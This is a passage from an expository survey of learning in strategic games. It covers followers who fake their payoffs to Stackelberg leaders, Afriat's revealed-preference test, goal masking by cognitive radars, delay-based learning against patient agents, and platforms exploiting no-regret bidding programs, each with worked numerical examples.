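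A careful leader might notice that no real payoffs would produce such abrupt responses. Birmpas and colleagues therefore construct a set of fake payoffs that has the same effect. For certain actions other than j, the fake payoff is minus the leader's payoff, as if the follower wanted only to harm the leader. For action j it is

−L(y, k) + α × [L(x, j) − L(y, j)],

where L is the leader's payoff, y is the strategy the leader is considering, k is the harmful action that is worst for the leader at x, and α is a positive number. When the leader plays x, the second term is zero, so j ties with k as the follower's best response. If the leader tries a strategy that would earn it more than x against action j, the second term becomes negative and the follower switches to a harmful action. The rest of the proof shows that the follower can always find a suitable α and set of harmful actions quickly.

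The follower chooses its target by maximising its true payoff, subject to the leader getting at least its maximin value. In the poaching example, the defender's maximin value is about −0.0025. A type-A poacher who pretended to care only about harming the defender would get 1.005, barely more than the 1 from imitating type B.

The follower can gain far more in other games. One of Birmpas and colleagues' examples amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Say the leader proposes how to split £1, and the follower can accept its share or take 1p from elsewhere, leaving the leader with nothing. A truthful follower accepts 1p, so the leader keeps 99p. If the follower instead refuses everything below 99p, the leader learns to offer 99p and keep 1p. If the follower pretended to have the whole £1 waiting elsewhere, the leader would get nothing whatever it offered and would have no reason to choose the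 split the follower wants. The follower can avoid this problem by pretending to have slightly less than £1. Birmpas and colleagues prove that in almost every game, the follower can get arbitrarily close to its best achievable payoff while leaving the leader with only one best choice.

A leader who takes behaviour at face value can be sure of earning only its maximin value, which it could have guaranteed with no data, however much data it collects. For example, a commuter who always refuses to yield can hold the turning driver to its maximin value of 0. Even this guarantee holds only if the follower keeps up the pretence after the leader has committed, unlike the commuter who yields 302 times and then refuses.

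The follower's deception doesn't always reduce the leader to its maximin value, because the follower seeks its own best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives the leader −1, above its maximin value of −2. The deception also requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs and the leader to treat any follower payoffs as possible. A defender who is sure that poachers dislike being caught could rule out some fake payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how much such limits would help and how the leader should defend itself.

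### When the leader has to learn from choices

Neither of these models includes what the follower loses by pretending while the leader is still learning. When the defender patrols area 1 on 60% of days, a type-A poacher gets 0.6 on average by attacking area 1 and −0.2 by attacking area 2, so the poacher loses 0.8 for each day spent imitating type B. If the test lasts ten days, the poacher needs more than eight days of the new patrols, at a gain of 1 a day, to gain overall.

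Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, model subsidies for greener choices, such as cycling, and include what people give up by misrepresenting their preferences. A regulator offers more to people who need more persuading. It assigns each person the profile that makes their past choices most likely. A keen cyclist who wants the larger subsidy therefore has to cycle less to pass for a reluctant one.

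Suppose a keen cyclist rides on 70% of days and values riding £2 a day more than the alternative. Reluctant cyclists ride on 50% of days. The regulator pays them £1 a ride and keen cyclists nothing. To keep the sums simple, assume the subsidy doesn't change how often anyone rides.

If the regulator accepted people's own reports, the keen cyclist could claim to be reluctant, go on riding on 70% of days and gain 70p a day. If the regulator learns from choices, the cyclist has to cut back to riding on 50% of days to seem reluctant, which loses 0.2 × £2 = 40p a day. Once the regulator is convinced, the subsidy brings in at most 0.5 × £1 = 50p a day, so the cyclist gains at most 10p a day overall.

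Araldo and colleagues prove that faking can't pay in any round before

1 + (2/D) × (C/R)².

C is the least that faking can cost per round, and R is the difference in the faker's average payoff between the highest and lowest subsidy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two profiles' choices, which measures how different they are. In this example C is 40p, R is 50p and D is about 0.08, so faking can't be profitable in the first 16 days. It might be profitable after that, but the formula doesn't show that it will be.

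Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can benefit from profiles that are hard to tell apart, because the faker then gains less in the early rounds. But a faker can imitate a similar profile with less change in behaviour. If reluctant cyclists rode on 60% of days instead of 50%, the formula would rule out faking for only 11 days.

The model was also tested in simulations based on records of how people travel in London, with subsidies of up to £0.90. Faking left travellers worse off when the regulator learned from their choices, and better off when it accepted their reports at once. The simulated travellers followed the same choice formula that the regulator assumed, so the test doesn't cover people who choose differently.

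In this model the faker must also stick to one false profile throughout. Araldo and colleagues argue that people can't plan anything much more elaborate, which is reasonable for someone deciding how to get to work. A professional poacher might fake only when it had little to lose by faking, or stop as soon as the defender had settled on its patrols. The result is reassuring for a modeller that can keep learning slowly, but the maximin floor is the safer assumption for one that learns quickly and then commits for a long time.

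### Afriat's test for a consistent goal

Sometimes the modelled party only wants to hide its goals. An adaptive radar changes its signal to suit the target it is tracking, and a target that knows what the radar is optimising can jam it more effectively. Hiding the radar's goal requires knowing what the target could infer from the radar's behaviour.

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat published a test for whether a series of choices fits any goal at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains the test with a buyer who faces different prices each day and spends the whole budget.

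Suppose a shopper has £10 a day for tea and coffee. On day 1, tea costs £1 a unit and coffee £2, and the shopper buys 2 units of tea and 4 of coffee. On day 2 the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 units of tea and 2 of coffee. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8, so the shopper passed over a cheaper basket both times. No utility function (a rule that scores every basket) can explain these choices if the shopper always prefers more to less.

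Afriat's test checks for such contradictions among any number of days. It looks for a value φ for each day's basket and a positive number λ for each day, which represents the value of an extra pound, such that

φ(s) − φ(k) ≤ λ(k) × (cost of day s's basket at day k's prices − budget)

for every pair of days s and k. In the example, the bracket is −£2 both ways round. The first basket would have to be worth more than the second and also less than it, so no values work. Afriat proved that if suitable values exist, some utility function explains all the choices, and that otherwise none does. A computer can check this quickly with a linear program.

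When the choices pass the test, it gives a set of utility functions, with the same kind of ambiguity as other feasible sets. The observer can use this set to predict what the buyer might choose at new prices. For the radar, the target's manoeuvres correspond to the prices, and the precision with which the radar measures each part of the target's motion to the basket.

### Giving up performance to hide a goal

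Krishnamurthy defines the margin of a utility function that passes Afriat's test as the amount by which the test's inequalities could be tightened before the function failed. If the true utility has a large margin, it lies well inside the feasible set, and an observer who picks an estimate from the middle of the set will probably come close to it. A party that wants to hide its true utility can change its choices so that this utility only just passes the test.

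Suppose a shopper's satisfaction is the number of units of tea multiplied by the number of units of coffee, and the prices and budget are the same as before. The shopper does best by spending half the money on each, which buys 5 units of tea and 2.5 of coffee on day 1, and the reverse on day 2. Day 2's basket would cost £12.50 on day 1, £2.50 over budget. Because the two baskets are equally satisfying, we can use this overrun as a simple measure of the margin.

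| Day 1 basket (tea, coffee) | Overrun | Satisfaction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2.5 | £2.50 | 12.5 | None |
| 4.5 and 2.75 | £1.75 | 12.4 | 1% |
| 4 and 3 | £1.00 | 12.0 | 4% |
| 3.33 and 3.33 | £0 | 11.1 | 11% |

The shopper can remove 60% of the margin by giving up 4% of its satisfaction. Near the best choice, a small change in the basket hardly affects satisfaction but reduces the margin in direct proportion. The shopper therefore gives up little satisfaction when it begins masking, and more with each further step towards full masking.

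*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) is named for this reversal, in which the observed party works against an observer using inverse reinforcement learning. In Krishnamurthy's version, the decision-maker works out its best choices and their margin. It then picks a masking level η between 0 and 1 and looks for the choices that lose the least utility while keeping the margin at or below (1 − η) times its original size. At η = 0 nothing changes, and at η = 1 the true utility lies on the edge of the feasible set. The calculation may find only a locally best answer, so the decision-maker could give up more utility than necessary.

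How much a party must change its behaviour to hide its goal depends on the goal. In *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021) simulated a radar responding to 50 random manoeuvres and compared two utilities, the sum of the radar's precision in two directions and the sum of the squares. For the same margin, the radar had to change its responses only about a tenth as much with the squared utility.

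In the 2022 paper, an observer already knows the decision-maker's goal and wants to learn its resource limits. The decision-maker hides these limits by slightly overusing its resources. In a simulation of 100 rounds, hiding them more thoroughly required more overuse.

Pattanayak and colleagues measure success by the margin, as does the 2022 simulation, so neither experiment shows how much worse an adversary's jamming would become. Masking should work best against an observer who relies on one estimate from the middle of the feasible set. An observer who prepares for every utility in the set is harder to fool, because by this measure the set still contains the true utility.

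### The effect of noise

Noise in the observer's measurements can help a party hide. Suppose the observer's estimate of what each basket would have cost can be wrong by up to £1.50. The shopper's best baskets, with an overrun of £2.50, would still pass the test. The baskets with an overrun of £1 might fail, and the observer could wrongly conclude that the shopper has no consistent goal. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the radar sets a limit on how much performance it will lose, then chooses the responses most likely to cause this mistake in the observer's statistical test.

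The hiding party can also suffer from noise. If the radar misjudges the conditions that the target has created, its responses may leave a larger margin than it intended. Pattanayak and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

Φ(c/σ)^K,

where K is the number of rounds, σ is the size of the noise, c is a constant that depends on the problem, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution.

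This guarantee gets weaker as the noise shrinks. Over 100 rounds, it limits the chance of failure to about 3 in 100 million when σ equals c, but only to 87% when σ is a third of c. The limit rises to 100% as the noise disappears. This is a weakness of the formula, since without noise a solution to the masking problem meets its target by design.

### An observer who expects masking

In all of this work on masking, the observer assumes the choices are unmasked. An observer that expected masking might be able to undo it. If it knew that the shopper always removes 60% of the margin, it could work out from a £1 overrun that the original was £2.50. The shopper could respond by varying the masking level, and the observer would then have to allow for that too.

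Pattanayak and colleagues consider treating this as a Stackelberg game with the observer as leader, but set the idea aside because the game may have no unique equilibrium in which neither side randomises. In their work on resource limits, they also ask how the observer could design probes that make masking likely to fail. They answer neither question in these papers, and Krishnamurthy's 2025 method still assumes that the observer suspects nothing.

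## Learning from a party that knows it is being modelled

A modeller who expects to be misled can discourage deception without detecting it. Pretending usually means giving something up, as the keen cyclist did by riding less to seem reluctant. If the modeller makes the later gain from pretending smaller than that loss, honest behaviour becomes the better choice for the other party.

Suppose a seller offers the same buyer one item a day. The seller knows only that the item is worth between 0 and £1 to the buyer, so each day it offers the midpoint of the remaining range and uses the buyer's answer to halve that range. The true value is 80p. An honest buyer accepts the first price of 50p and gains 30p, and accepts 75p the next day and gains 5p. A buyer who refuses 50p gains nothing that day, but the seller concludes that the value is below 50p and tries 25p next. The buyer accepts and gains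 55p. After two days the dishonest buyer is ahead by 20p, and the seller will never charge more than 50p again.

### Regret

Researchers measure a modeller's losses during learning as regret, which is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy minus the payoff the modeller earned. In games with a leader and a follower, the comparison has to account for the follower's reaction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) defines regret against the best fixed rule, given how people would have responded to that rule. For the seller, the best fixed price is 80p, assuming the buyer accepts when indifferent, so selling at 50p for 100 days gives a regret of £30.

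A good learning method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret grows in proportion to √T, for example, the average regret per round is a tenth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

Most methods with such guarantees assume that the follower is myopic. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes this assumption and describes it as consistent with the literature. The assumption is reasonable for customers who visit a website once, but not for a buyer who comes back every day.

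### Waiting before using a response

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) has the leader wait D rounds before using any response. The follower discounts later payoffs by a factor of γ per round, which can reflect impatience or the chance that it will still be there in the next round.

Suppose the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A response today can affect its payoffs only from D rounds ahead, and together those are worth at most

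γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ).

A follower who gave up more than this amount today would lose overall. Its response is therefore within γ^D / (1 − γ) of the best one. To keep this gap to 0.01, the leader has to wait as follows:

| γ | Average number of rounds the follower stays, if γ is the chance of staying | Rounds to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
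| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

For a driver who meets the same commuter every working day, 66 rounds is about three months and 917 is about three and a half years. If the commuter will keep the same job and discounts the future by only 5% a year, the wait is more than 250 years, so the method suits followers who are impatient or likely to leave soon.

The leader also needs a good upper limit on γ. If it waits 66 rounds because it believes γ is 0.9, but γ is really 0.99, the formula allows the follower to give up about 50 times the most it can earn in a round. The delay then guarantees nothing about the follower's honesty. The follower must also understand the delay, because a buyer who wrongly thinks the seller reacts at once would still have a reason to refuse the first offer.

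### Tolerating small errors

Even with a long enough wait, the buyer's responses are only nearly honest. With a tolerance of 1p, a buyer whose true value is 80p might refuse a price of 79.5p. A seller who took this refusal literally would permanently rule out the true value.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore discard less of the range after each response. The seller still tests the middle of the range, but allows for an error of a quarter of its width. If the buyer accepts 50p, the seller concludes only that the value is above 25p. Each test removes a quarter of the range instead of half, so finding the value to within about 1p takes 16 tests instead of 7.

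After each test, the seller makes a batch of offers at a price that is almost certainly below the buyer's value, and ignores the responses. The buyer has no reason to refuse these offers. Later batches are longer, because a narrower range requires more accurate responses. The 16 tests and their batches take about 950 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 13,000 if it is 0.99, according to the formula for batch length. The seller makes a sale in most of these rounds, but at first the only safe price is zero, so with γ at 0.9 it gives the item away for about 77 rounds.

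A cruder method is to run D copies of an ordinary learner in rotation, so that each copy handles every Dth round. This can multiply the regret by D. With batches, the follower's patience often only adds to the regret. For a buyer with a fixed value, the seller's regret grows at most like

log T + H log H, where H = 1 / (1 − γ).

Earlier results imply that no method can avoid a loss that grows at least in proportion to H. The guarantee is therefore empty if the buyer's horizon is as long as the whole relationship.

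### Patrols and unknown patience

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the same approach to security games. If an attacker chooses a target at its current level of protection, the best defence must give that target at least roughly that much protection. The defender therefore raises its lower limit on the target's protection and tests again. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas with the best earlier method it grew with the cube of the number of targets.

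The search ends near a defence that makes several targets equally attractive, so a nearly honest attacker could pick any of them. The defender therefore slightly reduces protection on the target it would prefer the attacker to choose. In the earlier example with a plain and a forest, the rangers would patrol the plain on just under 66.5% of days instead of 66.7%. A poacher willing to give up at most 0.01 of payoff would then go to the plain. This margin lowers the rangers' payoff by only about 0.003 a day.

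The margin depends on the poacher being rational as well as impatient, because delay does nothing to prevent a noisy-rational poacher's mistakes.

If the defender doesn't know γ, it can run several searches in parallel, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. An attacker may fool the searches with short delays, but not those with long enough delays. Each search keeps a range of plausible defences. The defender starts with the ranges from the longest delays and adds those from shorter delays as long as all the ranges overlap. Regret is larger than when γ is known, but it still grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, provided the attacker's horizon is short compared with the whole interaction.

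### A limit on the total amount of deception

Delay can't help against a follower who values later payoffs as much as immediate ones. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) limits how far the follower's behaviour can depart from its honest response over the whole interaction, instead of using discounting.

In their game, the leader announces how it will react to whatever the follower does, as a tax code does. The best rule depends on a number that only the follower knows. The leader estimates this number from noisy observations of past actions, and the follower knows how the estimate works. For one choice of the game's parameters, the follower's expected cost in each round, apart from a constant, is

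1.44 × (departure from honest response)² + 0.077 × (estimate − 3 × true number)².

The first term is what the follower loses by misleading the leader, and the second is what it gains. A follower whose number is 1 would like the leader to believe its number is 3. The budget C limits the expected total of the first term over all T rounds.

Güçlü and colleagues prove that the leader's regret in the worst case grows in proportion to

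max(log T, min(C, T)).

The log T term comes from ordinary noise. After t rounds of honest responses, the squared error of the estimate is about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9, so a budget of 5 hardly matters. A budget of 100 raises the regret to about 100 units, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors. With a budget of 10,000, the leader loses a fixed amount every round, and learning never reduces that loss.

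### Why small lies pay

The proof that no leader can do better relies on imitation. Suppose a leader correctly learns that an honest follower's number is 1.4. A follower whose number is 1 can produce the same actions by adding a constant to its honest response in every round, and the leader will then conclude that its number is 1.4 too. This adds 0.049 a round to the follower's cost, but reduces the second term of that cost by 0.111. The second follower therefore has a reason to imitate the first whenever the leader is accurate about the first, so no leader can be accurate about both.

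If the follower halves the lie, its loss from telling it falls to a quarter but the benefit falls only to about half, so a small enough lie always leaves the follower better off. The budget determines how large a lie the follower can keep up. With a budget of 100 over 10,000 rounds, it could pass for a follower whose number is 0.18 higher. The follower's loss per round and the leader's squared error both grow with the square of the lie, so the leader's regret is proportional to the budget.

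The leader can achieve the best possible rate by correcting its past observations for the effect of its own earlier estimates, then averaging them all. It can do this without knowing the budget C, and the follower only has to be roughly rational, but the leader does need C to work out how much it might lose. If the budget is ten times larger than the leader assumed, the regret can be ten times larger, up to the point where the leader loses a fixed amount every round. One way to estimate a budget would be to measure how hard people find it to change their behaviour, as in the Kenyan phone experiment.

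### When deception helps the leader

Manipulation can reduce the leader's regret if the leader's method is biased. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, the leader uses only the latest observation and doesn't scale it correctly, so its estimate averages 46% of the true number. The follower wants a higher estimate, so its manipulation moves the estimate closer to the true number. A budget of 0.0003 a round raises the average estimate to about 48% and reduces the leader's regret.

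However, by the paper's formula, manipulation can reduce this leader's regret by at most 0.3%, while a manipulation budget of 0.01 a round raises it by about 6%. The leader would gain far more from fixing its biased estimate than from being deceived. If it averaged its observations and scaled them correctly, its regret per round would shrink towards zero in the absence of manipulation.

### Paying for honest reports

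So far the follower has had one fixed goal. If its goal changes at random from round to round, its actions may not give the leader enough information, even when it is honest. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* that a leader who doesn't know the possible goals, and sees only best responses, can't make its average regret shrink to zero. It can if it also learns the follower's type after each round, in which case its total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T.

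A leader could ask the follower for its type, but the follower might lie. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) combines delay with a menu that makes reporting truthfully the follower's best choice. The leader announces what it will do for each type the follower might report, and the follower then reports one.

Suppose a delivery company has a customer who is in a hurry on some days and relaxed on others. Same-day delivery is worth £5 to the customer on a hurried day and £1 on a relaxed one. The company provides same-day delivery if the customer reports being hurried, and next-day delivery with a voucher if the customer reports being relaxed. With a 50p voucher, the customer would always claim to be hurried. With a voucher between £1 and £5, the customer does better by telling the truth on both kinds of day.

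The company wants to offer the smallest voucher that works, but has to learn that this is £1. On a relaxed day, the customer could turn down a £1.05 voucher and claim to be hurried, to make the company think that only a larger voucher will do. This loses 5p now and could bring larger vouchers later. Wu and colleagues limit the later gain to

2B × γ^D / (1 − γ),

where B is the largest payoff. If B is £5, γ is 0.9 and the company waits 66 rounds, the limit is just under 10p. A voucher of £1.10 is then enough to keep the customer honest. The extra 10p is a safety margin against lying, and a longer wait would make it smaller.

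The leader learns the follower's preferences by offering different options and narrowing down where the follower's choice changes, much as the seller narrows down a price. It doesn't need to see the follower's actions or payoffs. The leader can restrict itself to menus that reward honesty without lowering the best payoff it could achieve, a result called the revelation principle. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

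Wu and colleagues don't require the leader to know γ, because the delay grows with the length of the interaction and eventually becomes long enough for any γ below 1. But it grows so slowly that a plan with 1,000 updates uses a delay of only 49 rounds, and reaching the 917 rounds needed when γ is 0.99 would take more than 10 trillion updates. The constants in the regret bound also grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A leader with a realistic number of rounds would therefore still need to estimate the follower's patience. If the follower is more patient than the leader assumes, the 10p margin may be too small and the reports can be false again.

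### When the learning rule gives the modeller away

A modeller also reveals something about itself as it learns. If the other party knows the learning rule, it can choose its behaviour to steer the modeller or find out what the modeller wants.

Many standard learning rules, which economists call no-regret rules, guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well, on average, as the best single action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that an opponent can sometimes earn more against such a learner than it would as the leader in a Stackelberg game. The learner can prevent this by meeting a stricter standard, low swap regret. It must then also have little to gain from replacing every use of one action with another, such as playing paper every time it played rock. This result covers games in which the opponent knows the learner's payoffs.

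Even the stricter standard fails when the learner has a lasting secret. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) gives the example of an advertiser that uses a program to bid on an advertising platform. An advert is worth either £2 or £4 to the advertiser, and the platform doesn't know which. In each round, the platform sets a minimum price and the program decides whether to bid enough to win.

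The platform first sets the price at £3. The program shifts towards actions that have paid well, so it bids more often if the advert is worth £4 and less often if it is worth £2. The platform soon learns which value is correct. If it is £4, the platform charges £3.99 from then on.

Suppose the first stage lasts 100 rounds and the second 9,900. Always bidding would have earned the advertiser £100 in the first stage and £99 in the second. The program earns nearly as much, so it has little regret. If the platform instead had to choose one price for everyone, and thought that 40% of advertisers had the higher value, it would charge £2, since charging £4 would bring in only £1.60 on average. The £4 advertiser would then have earned £2 a round, or £20,000 in total. Regret doesn't include this loss because it is calculated using the prices the platform actually charged, even though the program's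 own bids caused the price to rise.

Okumura proves that a platform can do this to every no-regret rule, leaving the advertiser with almost nothing in the long run. Slow learning isn't a defence by itself. For example, if a rule tests every action for a fixed period and then commits to whichever did best, the platform can offer good terms during the test and raise the price afterwards.

### Testing the other side and threatening to leave

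In the first stage of Okumura's remedy, the program tries every action equally often, whatever the advert is worth, so nobody can infer the value from its behaviour. It then looks for the best action as usual, while checking that prices and results still match those of the first stage. If they differ by more than chance could explain, it stops bidding permanently.

A platform that wants revenue therefore has to keep its terms roughly constant and choose them before it can learn the advertiser's value. In the long run, the advertiser earns at least as much as it would if the platform made its most profitable single offer to all advertisers. If the platform's terms don't depend on the bids, the program also learns about as fast as any method can.

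The longer the first stage, the smaller the change the program can detect. Over a million rounds, the faster of Okumura's two versions tries each action 1,000 times and the slower one about 24,000 times. With Okumura's confidence intervals, the faster version could miss a price rise equal to a third of the highest possible price, and the slower one could miss a rise of about 7% of that price.

The advertiser needs the platform to care about revenue, but doesn't need to know how patient the platform is. If the platform is careless or hostile, the program may stop bidding permanently and give up all later profit, although its average payoff can't fall much below zero in the long run. The program may also stop permanently because the market has changed for reasons unrelated to its bids.

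The threat works because the platform loses money when the advertiser leaves. The turning driver has no such threat against a commuter who refuses to yield, because opting out would mean waiting at the junction every morning, which is what the commuter wants.
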